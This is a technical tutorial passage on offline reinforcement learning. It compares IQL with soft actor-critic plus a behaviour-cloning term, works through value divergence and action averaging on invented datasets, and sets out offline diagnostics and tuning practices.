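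Kostrikov and colleagues describe dividing locomotion rewards by the difference between the highest and lowest trajectory return in the dataset, but the version in Kang and colleagues also multiplies the result by 1,000. Without that factor, the gap in return between the best and worst trajectories would be 1, individual advantages would be tiny, and at β = 3 nearly every weight would be close to 1. Anyone who applies IQL to a new dataset should check the spread of βA before training the policy for long. If almost all the weights are near 1, the training amounts to plain behaviour cloning, and if many reach the ceiling of 100, those actions get the same weight even when their advantages differ.

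The drop in performance from training the policy afterwards is harder to explain. The policy does not affect the values, and Kostrikov and colleagues present the two schedules as interchangeable. One possible reason is that a policy trained alongside the critics learns from many slightly different versions of them, whose errors partly average out, whereas a policy trained afterwards fits the errors of one final critic. The published code trains everything together, so a reimplementation that follows the two-stage description in the original paper may score well below the published figures.

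The 14.6% entry is probably mislabelled. Kang and colleagues attribute this loss to a policy whose spread is the same in every state, but that is the official setting, and they write in their appendix that IQL requires it. Elsewhere they report that letting the spread vary by state makes a negligible difference to IQL, while passing the Gaussian's samples through a tanh function, which squeezes them into the allowed range, hurts performance. The 14.6% loss therefore most likely belongs to the tanh version. The safe choice either way is the original setting, a learned constant spread with no tanh applied to the samples.

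Some popular additions have little effect on IQL. Layer normalisation, which standardises the activations inside a network, greatly helped another algorithm in the study but lowered IQL's score by about 2.4%. These percentages come from three seeds on locomotion tasks, so small differences between them mean little. A higher τ lowered the score on these tasks but would probably raise it on a dataset that needs stitching. Rescaling should carry over to other tasks more reliably, because it follows from the form of the AWR weights.

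## Training SAC with a behaviour-cloning term

SAC+BC is soft actor-critic with a penalty added to the actor's objective. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced soft actor-critic in 2018 for learning by trial and error. Unlike IQL, SAC+BC uses value estimates for unrecorded actions in its targets, and it relies on the penalty to keep those actions close to recorded ones.

### Soft actor-critic step by step

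SAC's actor is stochastic. For each state, a network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for each action dimension. The program samples from these Gaussians and applies tanh to keep each value between −1 and 1. Below, a is a recorded action and ã is an action sampled from the actor.

The actor maximises E[Q(s, ã) − α log π(ã | s)]. The second term is an entropy bonus, weighted by α. On average it is larger when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, which keeps an online agent exploring.

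For a fixed critic and a policy that can take any shape, the best action density at each state is proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / α). The critic in the invented dataset is 5 + a, so α = 0.2 gives a density proportional to exp(5a). Its mean is 0.80, and 92% of its samples lie above 0.5, the largest recorded action. The entropy bonus spreads probability around the maximum but does not move the maximum towards the data.

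SAC computes each sampled action from the mean, the standard deviation and random noise, so the gradient can pass back through the critic into the actor. Each update then shifts the sampled actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. When the estimate follows the line 5 + a, this always means larger actions, even beyond the largest recorded action.

SAC also trains two critics from different random starting weights. Both learn by squared error towards the same target,

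y = r + γ [min(Q̂₁(s′, ã′), Q̂₂(s′, ã′)) − α log π(ã′ | s′)],

where ã′ is a fresh sample from the actor at s′ and the hats mark target networks. As in IQL, the smaller estimate counters overestimation from noise. In the earlier example of two worthless actions with estimates of +1 or −1, the larger estimate averaged 0.5. If each estimate is itself the smaller of two independent ones, it equals +1 only a quarter of the time, and the larger of the two then averages −0.125.

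That correction depends on the two critics making different errors. Two straight lines fitted to the same three records both give 6 at a = 1, so taking the smaller value does not lower the estimate.

The critic's loss uses the actor's action ã′ even if the log contains no similar action. With α = 0.2, the target for a transition into s′ averages 5.11 in the invented dataset, although the best recorded action would give only 4.95. The next actor update uses a critic trained on the higher target.

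### Plain SAC on a fixed log

The runs by Kumar and colleagues on expert data showed that SAC can fail badly offline. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studied a milder case, in which the agent trained on a log and could then continue training in the simulator. The log held 15 expert demonstrations of HalfCheetah and 100 weaker trajectories from a policy that imitated them. SAC with this data did about as well as SAC that started with no data.

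Nair and colleagues then trained SAC's actor to imitate the logged actions first. Performance still dropped at the start of online training, and afterwards it resembled learning from scratch. The drop probably happened because the critic's inflated estimates pulled the actor away from what it had learned. A poor initial policy can't explain it, since the actor was already competent.

A comparison with BEAR, Kumar and colleagues' constrained method, supports this explanation. BEAR learned a much better policy than SAC in offline training. When Nair and colleagues loosened its constraint, it showed a similar early dip. These results come from one simulated task, which they chose partly because it accentuates the differences between algorithms.

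Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a related test on TD3, an algorithm similar to SAC but with a deterministic actor. Without a behaviour-cloning term, TD3 performed poorly on most of their locomotion datasets. The exceptions were some of those collected with random policies, which cover a wide range of actions.

### Adding the behaviour-cloning term

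SAC+BC changes the actor's objective to

J(π) = E[λ Q(s, ã) − α log π(ã | s) − (ã − a)²],

where s and a come from the same record and ã is the actor's own action in that state. The last part is the BC term. The weight λ sets how much the critic's estimate counts against it.

The BC term leaves the critic's loss unchanged, so it can protect the critic only through ã′, the action the actor samples at s′. In most logs, the next state s′ of one record is the state s of the following record. The BC term therefore also pulls the actor towards the action recorded at s′, and the target evaluates the critic near state-action pairs in the data. The last record of a truncated trajectory is an exception, because the log has no action for its final s′.

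The invented dataset shows how far the actor moves. Leave out the entropy bonus and let the actor choose a single action m. The three recorded actions are equally common, so the objective is λ(5 + m) minus the average of (m − a)² over −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = mean recorded action + λ × (slope of the critic) / 2.

The mean recorded action is 0 and the slope is 1, so m = λ/2. At λ = 0.5 the actor chooses 0.25, where the critic's estimate of 5.25 is a sensible interpolation between two records. The target for a transition into s′ is then 0.9 × 5.25 ≈ 4.73, between SARSA's 4.5 and the 4.95 from the best record. At λ = 1 the actor chooses 0.5, the edge of the data. For larger λ it chooses actions outside the recorded range, reaching a = 1 at λ = 2.

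The formula also shows that the BC term pulls the actor towards the mean recorded action, regardless of how good the recorded actions are. Suppose the log contains action −0.5 eight times and the other two actions once each. The mean recorded action is now −0.35, and at λ = 0.5 the actor chooses −0.10. On the same records, IQL with β = 3 would give a mean action of 0.19, because its advantage weights are smaller for the eight poor actions. SAC+BC can compensate only by using a larger λ, which also gives the critic's errors more influence.

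The average of the logged actions can be an action that rarely appears in the log. If half the drivers in a log steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the squared penalty is smallest for steering straight ahead.

### When the restraint is strong enough

The looping dataset, where the greedy target grew without limit, is a harder test. The target for action 0.5 is now 0.55 + 0.9 × Q(m), where m is the actor's current choice. In each round, the critic refits its line to the three records, and the actor then moves to its new optimum. Every method in the table starts from a target of 5.95, which the greedy rule produced after one round. The last column uses Fujimoto and Gu's rule, which sets λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q on the recorded actions.

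| Round | Greedy maximum | BC term, λ = 1 | BC term, λ from the 2.5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95 | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| 2 | 6.49 | 6.13 | 5.64 |
| 3 | 7.14 | 6.44 | 5.39 |
| 4 | 7.92 | 7.02 | 5.19 |
| 5 | 8.85 | 7.77 | 5.07 |
| Limit | none | none | 4.91 |

With the weaker behaviour-cloning term, the estimates still diverge. A steeper line moves the actor further from the recorded actions, where the higher estimate raises the next target and makes the line steeper again. Under the 2.5 rule, the actor stays close enough to the recorded actions for errors to shrink.

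Whether the target settles also depends on where it starts. At λ = 1, a target that starts just below 5.5 settles at 5.06, while one that starts just above 5.5 grows forever. Under the 2.5 rule, the dividing point is about 7.66. A BC term therefore lacks the guarantee that an expectile gives. Bad luck early in training, or too high a learning rate, could push a critic past the point where the penalty can control it.

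The limit of 4.91 is also well below 5.5, the true value of repeating action 0.5. The actor stays near the middle of the data, so the critic learns the value of staying there. IQL with τ = 0.7 gave a similar estimate of 4.95 for action 0.5.

### Scaling the critic against the penalty

Actions lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference in the BC term can't exceed 4, whereas Q scales with the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the original dataset by ten doesn't change the task, but it changes the critic to 50 + 10a, which has a slope of 10. At λ = 1, the formula for m then gives 5, so the actor goes to the boundary at a = 1, where the robot falls over.

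Fujimoto and Gu solve this by setting

λ = 2.5 / (mean of |Q(s, a)|),

where the mean runs over the recorded actions in each training batch. In the original dataset, the mean is 5, so λ is 0.5 and the actor chooses 0.25. With rewards ten times larger, the mean is 50, λ is 0.05, and the actor still chooses 0.25. The program treats λ as a constant when it computes gradients. The rule also keeps the size of the actor's updates similar across tasks, because the critic's gradient grows with the rewards too.

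The rule corrects for the scale of the rewards but not for a constant added to them. An extra reward of 1 at every step adds 10 to every value in an endless task with γ = 0.9. The critic becomes 15 + a, λ falls to 0.17, and the actor's output drops from 0.25 to 0.08, although the ranking of actions is the same. Tasks that give a constant reward for staying upright, or a constant penalty until the goal is reached, shift values in this way, so how much of the mean absolute Q is common to all actions is worth checking.

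One λ per batch also can't keep the BC and critic terms in balance across states. In a task with γ = 0.99 whose only reward is 1 on reaching the goal, wasting one step lowers the value by 0.0037 when 100 steps remain, but by only 0.00007 when 500 remain. Relative to the critic, the BC term is more than 50 times as strong in the more distant state, so the actor there does little more than imitate.

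In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) deal with this by replacing Q in the actor's objective with its logit, log(Q / (1 − Q)), which is possible when all values lie between 0 and 1. In the same example, a wasted step lowers the logit by about 0.016 in the nearer state and 0.010 in the distant one, so the balance hardly changes. They train the critic with a cross-entropy loss, which picks up small differences between low values better than squared error does. They describe the logits as crucial on long tasks.

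### How random the actor stays

The entropy bonus and the BC term together set the actor's spread. Take a one-dimensional Gaussian actor with mean m and variance σ², and ignore the tanh. Its entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²), and its average squared distance from a recorded action a is (m − a)² + σ². If the critic is flat or a straight line, the spread doesn't affect the average Q, so the part of the objective that depends on σ² is

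(α / 2) log σ² − σ².

The derivative, α / (2σ²) − 1, is zero at σ² = α/2. An entropy weight of α = 0.2 gives a variance of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. In the invented dataset at λ = 0.5, roughly a fifth of the samples centred on 0.25 would still exceed 0.5.

The squared penalty only pulls each sample towards a recorded action, so the actor's variance is α/2 whether the log comes from a perfectly consistent expert or a very noisy one. A cloning loss based on the likelihood of the recorded actions, −log π(a | s), would also fit their spread. A critic that curves downwards around m narrows the actor further, because samples on either side of m then have lower estimated values.

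Many SAC implementations adjust α during training until the entropy reaches a target, usually −1 per action dimension. For a Gaussian, that target corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.09. In the flat case, α then settles near 0.016. This adjustment is convenient here because it keeps the spread about the same when λ or the critic changes.

Park and colleagues found SAC+BC generally better than TD3+BC and ReBRAC, a later refinement of TD3+BC. They attribute the difference to the sampled actions in the actor's objective. Sampling averages the critic's estimates over a small neighbourhood of actions, so a narrow spike has less effect. For example, a bell-shaped spike with a width of 0.05 loses about half its height when the actor's standard deviation is 0.09. Averaging doesn't help with a straight slope like the one in the invented dataset, because samples on either side cancel out. The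 explanation is plausible but untested in the paper, whose nine ablations don't include the comparison with TD3+BC.

The entropy bonus also appears in SAC's critic target, where it is less useful offline. It raises the value of states in which the policy can remain random, which encourages exploration, but an offline agent can't explore. The effect can be large. At α = 0.2 and a variance of 0.1, each action dimension adds about 0.05 per step, which accumulates to about 5 at γ = 0.99. The bonus also shifts the mean absolute Q, and therefore λ.

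Fujimoto and Gu note that two well-known offline methods built on SAC, CQL and Fisher-BRC, dropped the entropy term from the target. When they undid these methods' implementation changes, performance fell significantly on many tasks, but they undid all the changes together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy term.

### Where SAC+BC comes from

No single paper defines SAC+BC. Nair and colleagues used SAC with an added behaviour-cloning loss as a baseline for AWAC, their algorithm for offline training followed by online training. They compared this baseline to earlier robotics methods that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of demonstrations, mainly to speed up online training.

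This first version matched AWAC on simulated HalfCheetah. In tasks on three real robots (turning a valve, opening a drawer and repositioning an object), it and the other baselines made poor use of the prior data and then improved slowly or not at all. These tests measure how well a method prepares an agent for online training, so they are weak evidence of how well SAC+BC works as a purely offline method.

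A year later, Fujimoto and Gu used the same idea in an offline algorithm, TD3+BC. They name the SAC+BC baseline and an unpublished course project as the two most similar pieces of earlier work. TD3+BC makes two changes to TD3. It uses the actor objective λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² with the 2.5 rule, and it rescales every state feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the dataset. A million training steps took 39 minutes on a GTX 1080, almost exactly as long as TD3 alone.

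In their ablations, removing the BC term lowered scores severely on most datasets, and removing the state rescaling usually lowered them slightly. Changing the constant 2.5 to 2 or 3 made practically no difference, but scores fell on some tasks at 1, where imitation dominates, and at 4, where the critic dominates. The full method never did worse than plain cloning, even on expert data. All of these tests used simulated locomotion, so they give little evidence about whether 2.5 suits a robot arm or a maze.

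Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put SAC in place of TD3 for CAPS, their method for respecting a cost limit. They cite Fujimoto and Gu's framework, but their printed objective has no λ:

Q(s, ã) − α log π(ã | s) − (ã − a)².

The paper's table of settings lists learning rates of 10⁻⁴ for the actor and 10⁻³ for the critic, but no weights for the Q, entropy or cloning terms.

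This omission could matter a great deal. In the CAPS experiments, a SAC+BC policy trained for reward earned about 2,745 over 1,000 steps in a HalfCheetah task, but only about 20 over the same number of steps in PointGoal1, where a simple robot moves to a goal. At γ = 0.99, these returns correspond to typical Q-values of roughly 270 and 2. The 2.5 rule would set λ to about 0.009 for HalfCheetah and 1.25 for PointGoal1. With λ = 1 in both tasks, the BC term would be weak in HalfCheetah and moderate in PointGoal1. Anyone who reproduces CAPS should check whether the released code rescales Q before relying on the printed formula.

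Park and colleagues give the most complete description, including both losses. Their weight multiplies the BC term instead of Q, so a BC weight of 10 is equivalent to λ = 0.1. They tuned the BC weight separately for each task and chose values from 0.1 to 10.

| Version | BC loss | Weight on Q | Entropy in the critic's target | Critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues, 2020 | cloning loss, without a formula in the main text | no formula in the main text | not specified in the main text | two in the paper's shared SAC code |
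| Fujimoto and Gu, 2021 (TD3+BC) | squared distance | 2.5 / mean absolute Q | none, as the actor is deterministic | two, smaller estimate |
| Chemingui and colleagues, 2024 | squared distance | 1 in the printed objective | critic loss not printed | one for reward and one for cost, as printed |
| Park and colleagues, 2025 | squared distance times 0.1 to 10 | 1, usually on logits | none | two, smaller estimate or average, depending on the task |

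The symbols differ as well. Fujimoto and Gu use α for the constant 2.5, Chemingui and colleagues use it for the entropy weight, and Park and colleagues use it for the BC weight and λ for the entropy weight. A setting copied from one paper can easily be assigned to the wrong parameter in another's code.

Programs also differ, more subtly, in whether they sum or average the squared distance over action dimensions. Fujimoto and Gu state a maximum of 4, which is correct for an average, while Park and colleagues write a sum. The simulated hand that opens a door in Nair and colleagues' experiments has 28 action dimensions, so summing makes the BC term 28 times as strong as averaging does.

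### The full algorithm

The version below combines the 2.5 rule with Park and colleagues' entropy-free target. H is the target entropy, and `done` means the same as in the IQL code.

```
rescale each state feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1
initialise actor π, critics Q1 and Q2, and entropy weight α
copy Q1 and Q2 into target networks T1 and T2

for each gradient step:
    draw a batch of (s, a, r, s′, done) from the dataset

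    sample ã′ from π(· | s′)
    y = r + γ · (1 − done) · min(T1(s′, ã′), T2(s′, ã′))
    update Q1 and Q2 to reduce the mean of
        (Q1(s, a) − y)² + (Q2(s, a) − y)²

    sample ã from π(· | s), keeping the gradient through the sample
    q = min(Q1(s, ã), Q2(s, ã))
    λ = 2.5 / mean of |Q1(s, a)|
    update π to reduce the mean of
        −λ · q + α · log π(ã | s) + mean over dimensions of (ã − a)²

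    update α to reduce the mean of −α · (log π(ã | s) + H)

    T1 = 0.995 · T1 + 0.005 · Q1
    T2 = 0.995 · T2 + 0.005 · Q2
```

The updates that use y and λ treat them as constants. The actor update needs the critic's gradient with respect to ã, but it must not change the critic's weights, because minimising the actor's loss would then also push up the critics' estimates. The α update treats log π as a constant and raises α whenever the actor's entropy is below the target.

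The BC term here averages over dimensions, so its effect on each dimension weakens as the number of dimensions, d, grows. A fixed α gives a variance of αd/2 in each dimension. The automatic adjustment compensates by lowering α.

In IQL, the values can be trained first and the policy afterwards. SAC with a behaviour-cloning term doesn't allow this, because the critic's targets depend on the current actor. Changing λ therefore changes the critic as well as the policy, so each new setting requires a full training run.

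### The order in which to tune

Three things need checking before any tuning. The recorded actions should fill the range from −1 to 1, because the BC term measures distance in those units. The `done` flag should mark only real endings. If it also marks time limits, the critic learns that the states where the recording stopped have no future value. When the policy runs, states must be rescaled with the same means and standard deviations as in training.

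The first training run should set λ to 0, which reduces the actor to cloning with a fixed amount of randomness. This run shows whether the network can imitate the logged actions and gives a baseline for the average squared distance between ã and a. The distance won't reach zero, because recorded actions vary and the actor is random.

The next run turns on the critic, with the constant set to 2.5. The increase in average squared distance compared with the cloning run measures how far the actor has moved. In the invented dataset at λ = 0.5, the increase is 0.25², or about 0.06. If the actor went to the boundary at a = 1, the increase would be 1. An increase close to zero means the critic has almost no influence. A large increase that continues throughout training, along with growing estimates of Q, looks like the feedback in the looping dataset.

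The strength of the BC term deserves most of the tuning effort. Fujimoto and Gu's results suggest that small steps such as 2 to 3 are not worth trying, so it makes sense to change the constant by a factor of about three each time. Data from good policies generally calls for a smaller constant and mixed or poor data for a larger one, as in the example with eight bad records. On difficult tasks, the best setting can be far from the default, as Park and colleagues' hundredfold range of weights shows.

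*Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this search by adjusting the strength of the constraint during training. With a single configuration, the method outperformed other adaptive methods across 39 datasets. However, it requires second-order gradients, which make it considerably more complicated than the baseline.

The entropy target is the next setting to tune. The usual −1 per dimension is a reasonable start, and a lower value suits tasks that need precise movements. The next step is to compare using the smaller of the two critic estimates with using their average. Park and colleagues used the smaller one for tasks with a robot arm and the average for a humanoid in a maze. On their largest datasets, ten critics did no better than two, and changing the learning rate or how fast the target networks update didn't help substantially,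 so those settings can be tuned last.

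## Where each algorithm still meets unseen actions, and how to detect errors

Unrecorded actions can cause problems when the program computes the critic's target, when it updates the actor, and when the finished policy runs. In the first two steps, IQL evaluates only recorded actions, while SAC+BC evaluates actions from its own actor.

| Moment | IQL | SAC+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's target | V(s′), fitted to the values of recorded actions | Q̂ at the actor's own action in s′ |
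| Actor's update | Q̂ at the recorded action sets the weight for imitating it | The gradient of Q at the actor's own action moves the actor |
| Deployment | The policy can output an unrecorded action | The policy can output an unrecorded action |

### How actor and critic mislead each other

Kostrikov and colleagues note that IQL's policy does not influence its values. If the policy trains badly, a programmer can therefore train a new one from the same critic. In SAC+BC, a bad actor can also damage the critic through the feedback seen in the looping dataset, and fixing this requires a full training run.

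In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) measured how strong the BC term needs to be in this kind of method. They trained TD3+BC, the deterministic counterpart of SAC+BC, on nine locomotion datasets at 18 strengths of the term. The results below are converted to Fujimoto and Gu's constant, whose default is 2.5.

| Constant | Mean score | Dataset and strength combinations scoring below 20 |
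|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 3 | 66.6 | 0% |
| 5 to 20 | 41.9 | 28% |
| 24 to 80 | 19.3 | 67% |

The boundaries between the rows come from the average curve, so an individual task may fail earlier or later.

IQL's critic isn't necessarily more accurate away from the data. Choi and colleagues also trained two kinds of policy on IQL critics, one with AWR and one that maximised the critic's estimates under a cloning penalty. On expert data for two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the maximising policy failed at a setting where the AWR policy kept a high return. This isn't a fair comparison, because the same nominal setting need not allow both policies the same amount of movement. But it shows that maximising a critic's estimates can still produce a bad policy, even when the critic was trained only on recorded actions.

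*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports a more direct measurement. Its experiments trained critics with SARSA, which also uses only recorded actions, and then trained policies to maximise those critics' values without any constraint. Across four datasets, the recorded actions averaged 62% to 84% of the largest possible size, while the maximising actions averaged 95% to 99%. Layer normalisation barely changed this. The paper attributes the result to ReLU networks, which tend to become roughly linear outside their training data, much like the critic 5 + a in the invented dataset.

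### Between two good actions

IQL can also fail when no value estimate is inflated. Suppose the log contains actions −0.8 and 0.8 equally often in one state. They steer left and right around an obstacle, and each is worth 10. Action 0 hits the obstacle and is worth 0.

V is 10 at any τ, so both advantages are zero and AWR weights the two actions equally. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Programs often run the mean action at deployment, which here drives into the obstacle every time. Sampling from the Gaussian only partly avoids this, because 38% of samples fall between −0.4 and 0.4.

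If the action 0.8 is worth Δ more than −0.8, the mean action moves toward 0.8 and equals 0.8 tanh(βΔ/2). With Δ = 1, that is 0.20 at β = 0.5 and 0.72 at β = 3. When the two actions are equally good, the mean stays at 0 whatever β is.

This error does not show up in the value estimates. For a transition into this state with no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, IQL's target is 9. That target is correct for a driver who picks one side, but the deployed policy earns 0.

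SAC+BC has the same difficulty, because its BC term pulls the actor towards the mean recorded action, which here is 0. The critic can pull the actor away from 0 if its estimates slope there, but a critic fitted to two values of 10 may well be flat between them. SAC+BC then also uses the critic's estimate for action 0 in the target.

Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues found this averaging in trained networks (*Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They used AWAC, which trains its policy by the same weighted imitation as IQL, on data from simulated robots that had learned several different tasks. The mean of the learned Gaussian was far from the advantage-weighted distribution it was supposed to match.

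Trying to fix this with a more flexible policy made their results worse. They tried a mixture of five Gaussians, a normalising flow (a network that can represent complicated distributions) and a loss that favours a single peak. Performance collapsed in each case, mostly because the policy matched the recorded actions early in training and gave little weight to their values. They concluded that averaging is a useful regulariser.

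Other researchers have kept looking for a way around it. *ISEP* (2026) trains a policy that can represent separate groups of actions, and *Learning on One Mode* (2024) keeps the Gaussian but fits it to one highly rewarded group. These approaches don't necessarily contradict the earlier failures, because Cetin and colleagues tested their alternatives with AWAC and TD3. The critics in those algorithms depend on the actor, so a policy that settles too early also affects the values, which can't happen in IQL.

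### What IQL's caution costs

Suppose the robot in the invented dataset does not fall at a = 1, and the action is worth 6. The critic's line is then also correct outside the data. IQL still can't benefit, because AWR's mean action is a weighted average of recorded actions and never exceeds 0.5, whatever β is. SAC+BC reaches a = 1 at λ = 2 and earns 6. If the robot does fall, the same setting earns 0. The three records are identical in both cases, so choosing λ partly means guessing how well the critic generalises.

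*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* compares policies trained from the same value functions with AWR and with a gradient through the critic plus a cloning term. The gradient method was better or about as good in 15 of 16 settings. With IQL's values and exploratory data for a simulated walker, it scored 191 against AWR's 99. On Hopper, it scored 52 against AWR's 53.

These results don't necessarily contradict the failures that Choi and colleagues saw on expert data, which cover a narrow band of actions. Exploratory data cover many actions, so the critic has evidence over much of the range that the actor searches.

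Cetin and colleagues found a similar split when they used the critic to choose actions only at deployment. They sampled 50 actions from the trained policy and ran the one with the highest Q-value. For IQL, this raised the average AntMaze score from 65.2 to 77.2 but lowered the locomotion score from 88.1 to 72.3. They attribute the difference to AntMaze's better coverage.

A programmer can partly relax IQL's restriction to recorded actions by keeping its value losses and replacing AWR with the gradient method. A bad actor still can't affect the targets. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the weighted imitation but imitates improved actions found near the recorded ones. Both methods can output better actions than the log contains, and both depend on the critic's estimates for those actions being accurate.

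### Checks that need no environment

Practitioners who can't run the policy can compare its actions and values with the log, preferably on trajectories held out from training. The table applies four of these checks to the invented examples. The first two columns use the original dataset, and the third uses the obstacle example. Both critics are straight lines.

| | Actor at 0.25 | Actor at 1 | Actor at 0, between −0.8 and 0.8 |
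|---|---|---|---|
| True value | about 5.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Q at the actor's action minus mean Q of recorded actions | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Q at the actor's action minus best recorded value | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance to the nearest recorded action | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Disagreement between two critics | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The **gap in Q** is the average of Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) over recorded pairs. SAC+BC trains its actor to raise the first term, so a positive gap is normal, but one that keeps growing is a warning sign. IQL doesn't train its policy to raise that term directly, so a large positive gap would be surprising. A negative gap would mean that the policy's actions have lower estimates on average than the recorded ones. That could reveal the obstacle problem if the log includes crashes in similar states.

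The gap can be the same whether the actor has found a better action or is exploiting an error. In the table, it is 1 for the actor at a = 1, and it would still be 1 if that action really were worth 6. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of improving actions with a critic. The method that reached the highest Q also produced the actions farthest from the dataset, and those actions did not perform well. A large gap is therefore more worrying when the distance from the dataset is also large.

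**Q against possible returns.** If no reward exceeds r_max and r_max is positive, no discounted return can exceed r_max / (1 − γ). Subtracting 1 from every AntMaze reward makes the rewards −1 or 0, so any clearly positive Q is wrong. The limit is less useful in the looping dataset, where the largest reward is 5 and the limit is 50. Any value above 5.5 is already too high there, but the greedy target doesn't pass 50 until round 17.

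SAC+BC can exceed the limit through feedback between actor and critic. An expectile cannot exceed the values it is computed from, so a large violation in IQL is more likely to come from a bug, such as wrong `done` flags.

A tighter comparison uses returns from the log. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compared the average predicted value at the start of an episode with the dataset's average discounted return, which was −1.36. The algorithms generally overestimated it. CQL, a conservative method, came closest, while NFQ, which isn't conservative, overestimated heavily and varied widely. However, the behaviour policy produced the logged returns, and a better policy should exceed their average. A policy that joins good parts of several trajectories can exceed the best return in the log. The comparison is therefore good for finding absurd values but not moderate errors.

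**Distance to recorded actions.** Choi and colleagues compute the root-mean-square distance between the actor's action at each next state and the action recorded there. This can rank a worse policy above a better one. In the obstacle example, a policy that always chooses 0 has a distance of 0.8, while one that always chooses 0.8, and never crashes, has a distance of 1.13.

The distance to the nearest recorded action among similar states gives 0.8 and 0 instead. One way to compute it is to standardise the state features, find the 20 closest recorded states, and measure the distance from the policy's action to the closest of their actions. The same calculation on held-out recorded actions gives a baseline. For IQL, this distance is the most useful check because it can reveal averaging. For SAC+BC, it also shows whether the actor has gone beyond the recorded actions. It does not show whether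 a distant action is good, and with many state features even the closest states may not be very similar.

Choi and colleagues also measure the root-mean-square change in a critic's target when the actor's action replaces the recorded one. In the original invented dataset, with a discount factor of 0.9, this change is 0.37 when the actor's action is the mean recorded action, 0.43 when it is a = 0.25 and 0.97 when it is a = 1. The 0.37 is the minimum and comes from variation among the recorded actions. The measure is useful only for SAC+BC, because IQL's targets don't use the actor.

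**Disagreement between critics.** Both algorithms already train two critics, so comparing them takes little extra compute. Much larger disagreement at the policy's actions than at recorded ones suggests that the data do not determine the value of the policy's actions. Close agreement is much weaker evidence that the value is accurate, because the two critics can share an error, as the straight lines in the table do. Training several critics with separate targets would make the check more informative.

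**Spread across seeds and checkpoints.** A programmer can run several trained policies on the same recorded states and measure how much their actions differ. With IQL, the programmer can train several policies on one frozen critic, which separates variation in the policy from variation in the values. With SAC+BC, changing the seed changes both the policy and the values. Large differences between the actions show that the data and settings do not determine the policy well. Policies that agree can still share a mistake, as in the obstacle example, where every IQL seed would choose an action near 0.

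All five checks have a further blind spot. They use recorded states, but a deployed policy can drift into others.

### Choosing settings from the log alone

For both baselines, it is risky to pick the settings that maximise one of these checks. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains a policy to hold buses at stops so that they stay evenly spaced, picks settings by the average critic value at the end of training. In IQL, the ideal V rises with τ by construction, so this score favours the highest τ. In SAC+BC, it favours a weak BC term. In the invented dataset, maximising it would select λ = 2, where the estimate is 6 and the true value is 0, over λ = 0.5.

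Fitted Q evaluation is a fairer approach. It fixes each policy and trains a new critic to evaluate it, which puts all policies on the same scale. But the new critic's target contains the policy's action at s′, which may not be in the dataset, so extrapolation error returns. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) points out that in earlier work the method substantially overestimated values in several domains, and that tuning the evaluation itself required the environment.

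Their alternative learns an ensemble of models of how the environment responds. For policies that it trains inside the ensemble, the median return across the models predicts performance, and the spread indicates how reliable the prediction is. The predictions' average error was less than a quarter of that of fitted Q evaluation. Fellows and colleagues extended the approach to tuning other algorithms, including IQL and ReBRAC, and got results competitive with tuning in the environment. This is the most promising evidence so far that offline tuning can work for methods like IQL and SAC with behaviour cloning. However, the models all learn from the same log, so if it contains no fall at a = 1, they may all fail to predict one.

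*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) builds its model from the nearest recorded transitions. It chooses settings for agents that keep learning after deployment, which is easier than choosing them for a fixed policy.

If a few trial runs in the environment are possible, it is worth counting how many are used. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many published offline results depend on extensive, undocumented tuning in the environment. Their protocol allows each method a fixed number of episodes for choosing among trained policies, and each trial returns one episode's score. This test is realistic because a single episode can be a poor guide to how well a policy trained offline performs.

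### How a mean score hides instability

Fujimoto and Gu measured instability between episodes and between late checkpoints. They ran each final policy for ten episodes and recorded how far the worst episode fell short. They also took the last ten evaluations of each run, which were 5,000 updates apart, and recorded how far the worst evaluation fell short. TD3 trained online varied little on either measure, while all the offline algorithms they examined, including TD3+BC, varied widely on both.

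A mean score hides variation between episodes and between checkpoints. A policy that scores 100 in nine episodes and 10 in the tenth has a mean of 91, the same as a policy that scores 91 every time. If half the late checkpoints score 100 and half score 60, the reported mean is 80, and someone who can't test in the environment can't tell whether the checkpoint they deploy will score 100 or 60.

Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the instability arises because the policies never run in the environment during training and so generalise poorly to states outside the log. Random actions can't be the cause, because TD3+BC's actor is deterministic. Experiments with IQL in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* fit that explanation. When trained policies continued learning in the environment, their error on the states they visited fell, while their error on recorded states often stayed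 flat. Fujimoto and Gu did not test IQL or SAC+BC, but neither algorithm trains on the states its own policy reaches, so both probably have the same problem.

Online training doesn't guarantee stability either. *For SALE* (2023) trained TD3 online for 5 million steps and showed how averaging can hide sharp drops in performance within a single run. Each point on a typical learning curve averages 1,000 episodes, given ten episodes per evaluation, ten seeds and a smoothing window of ten evaluations.

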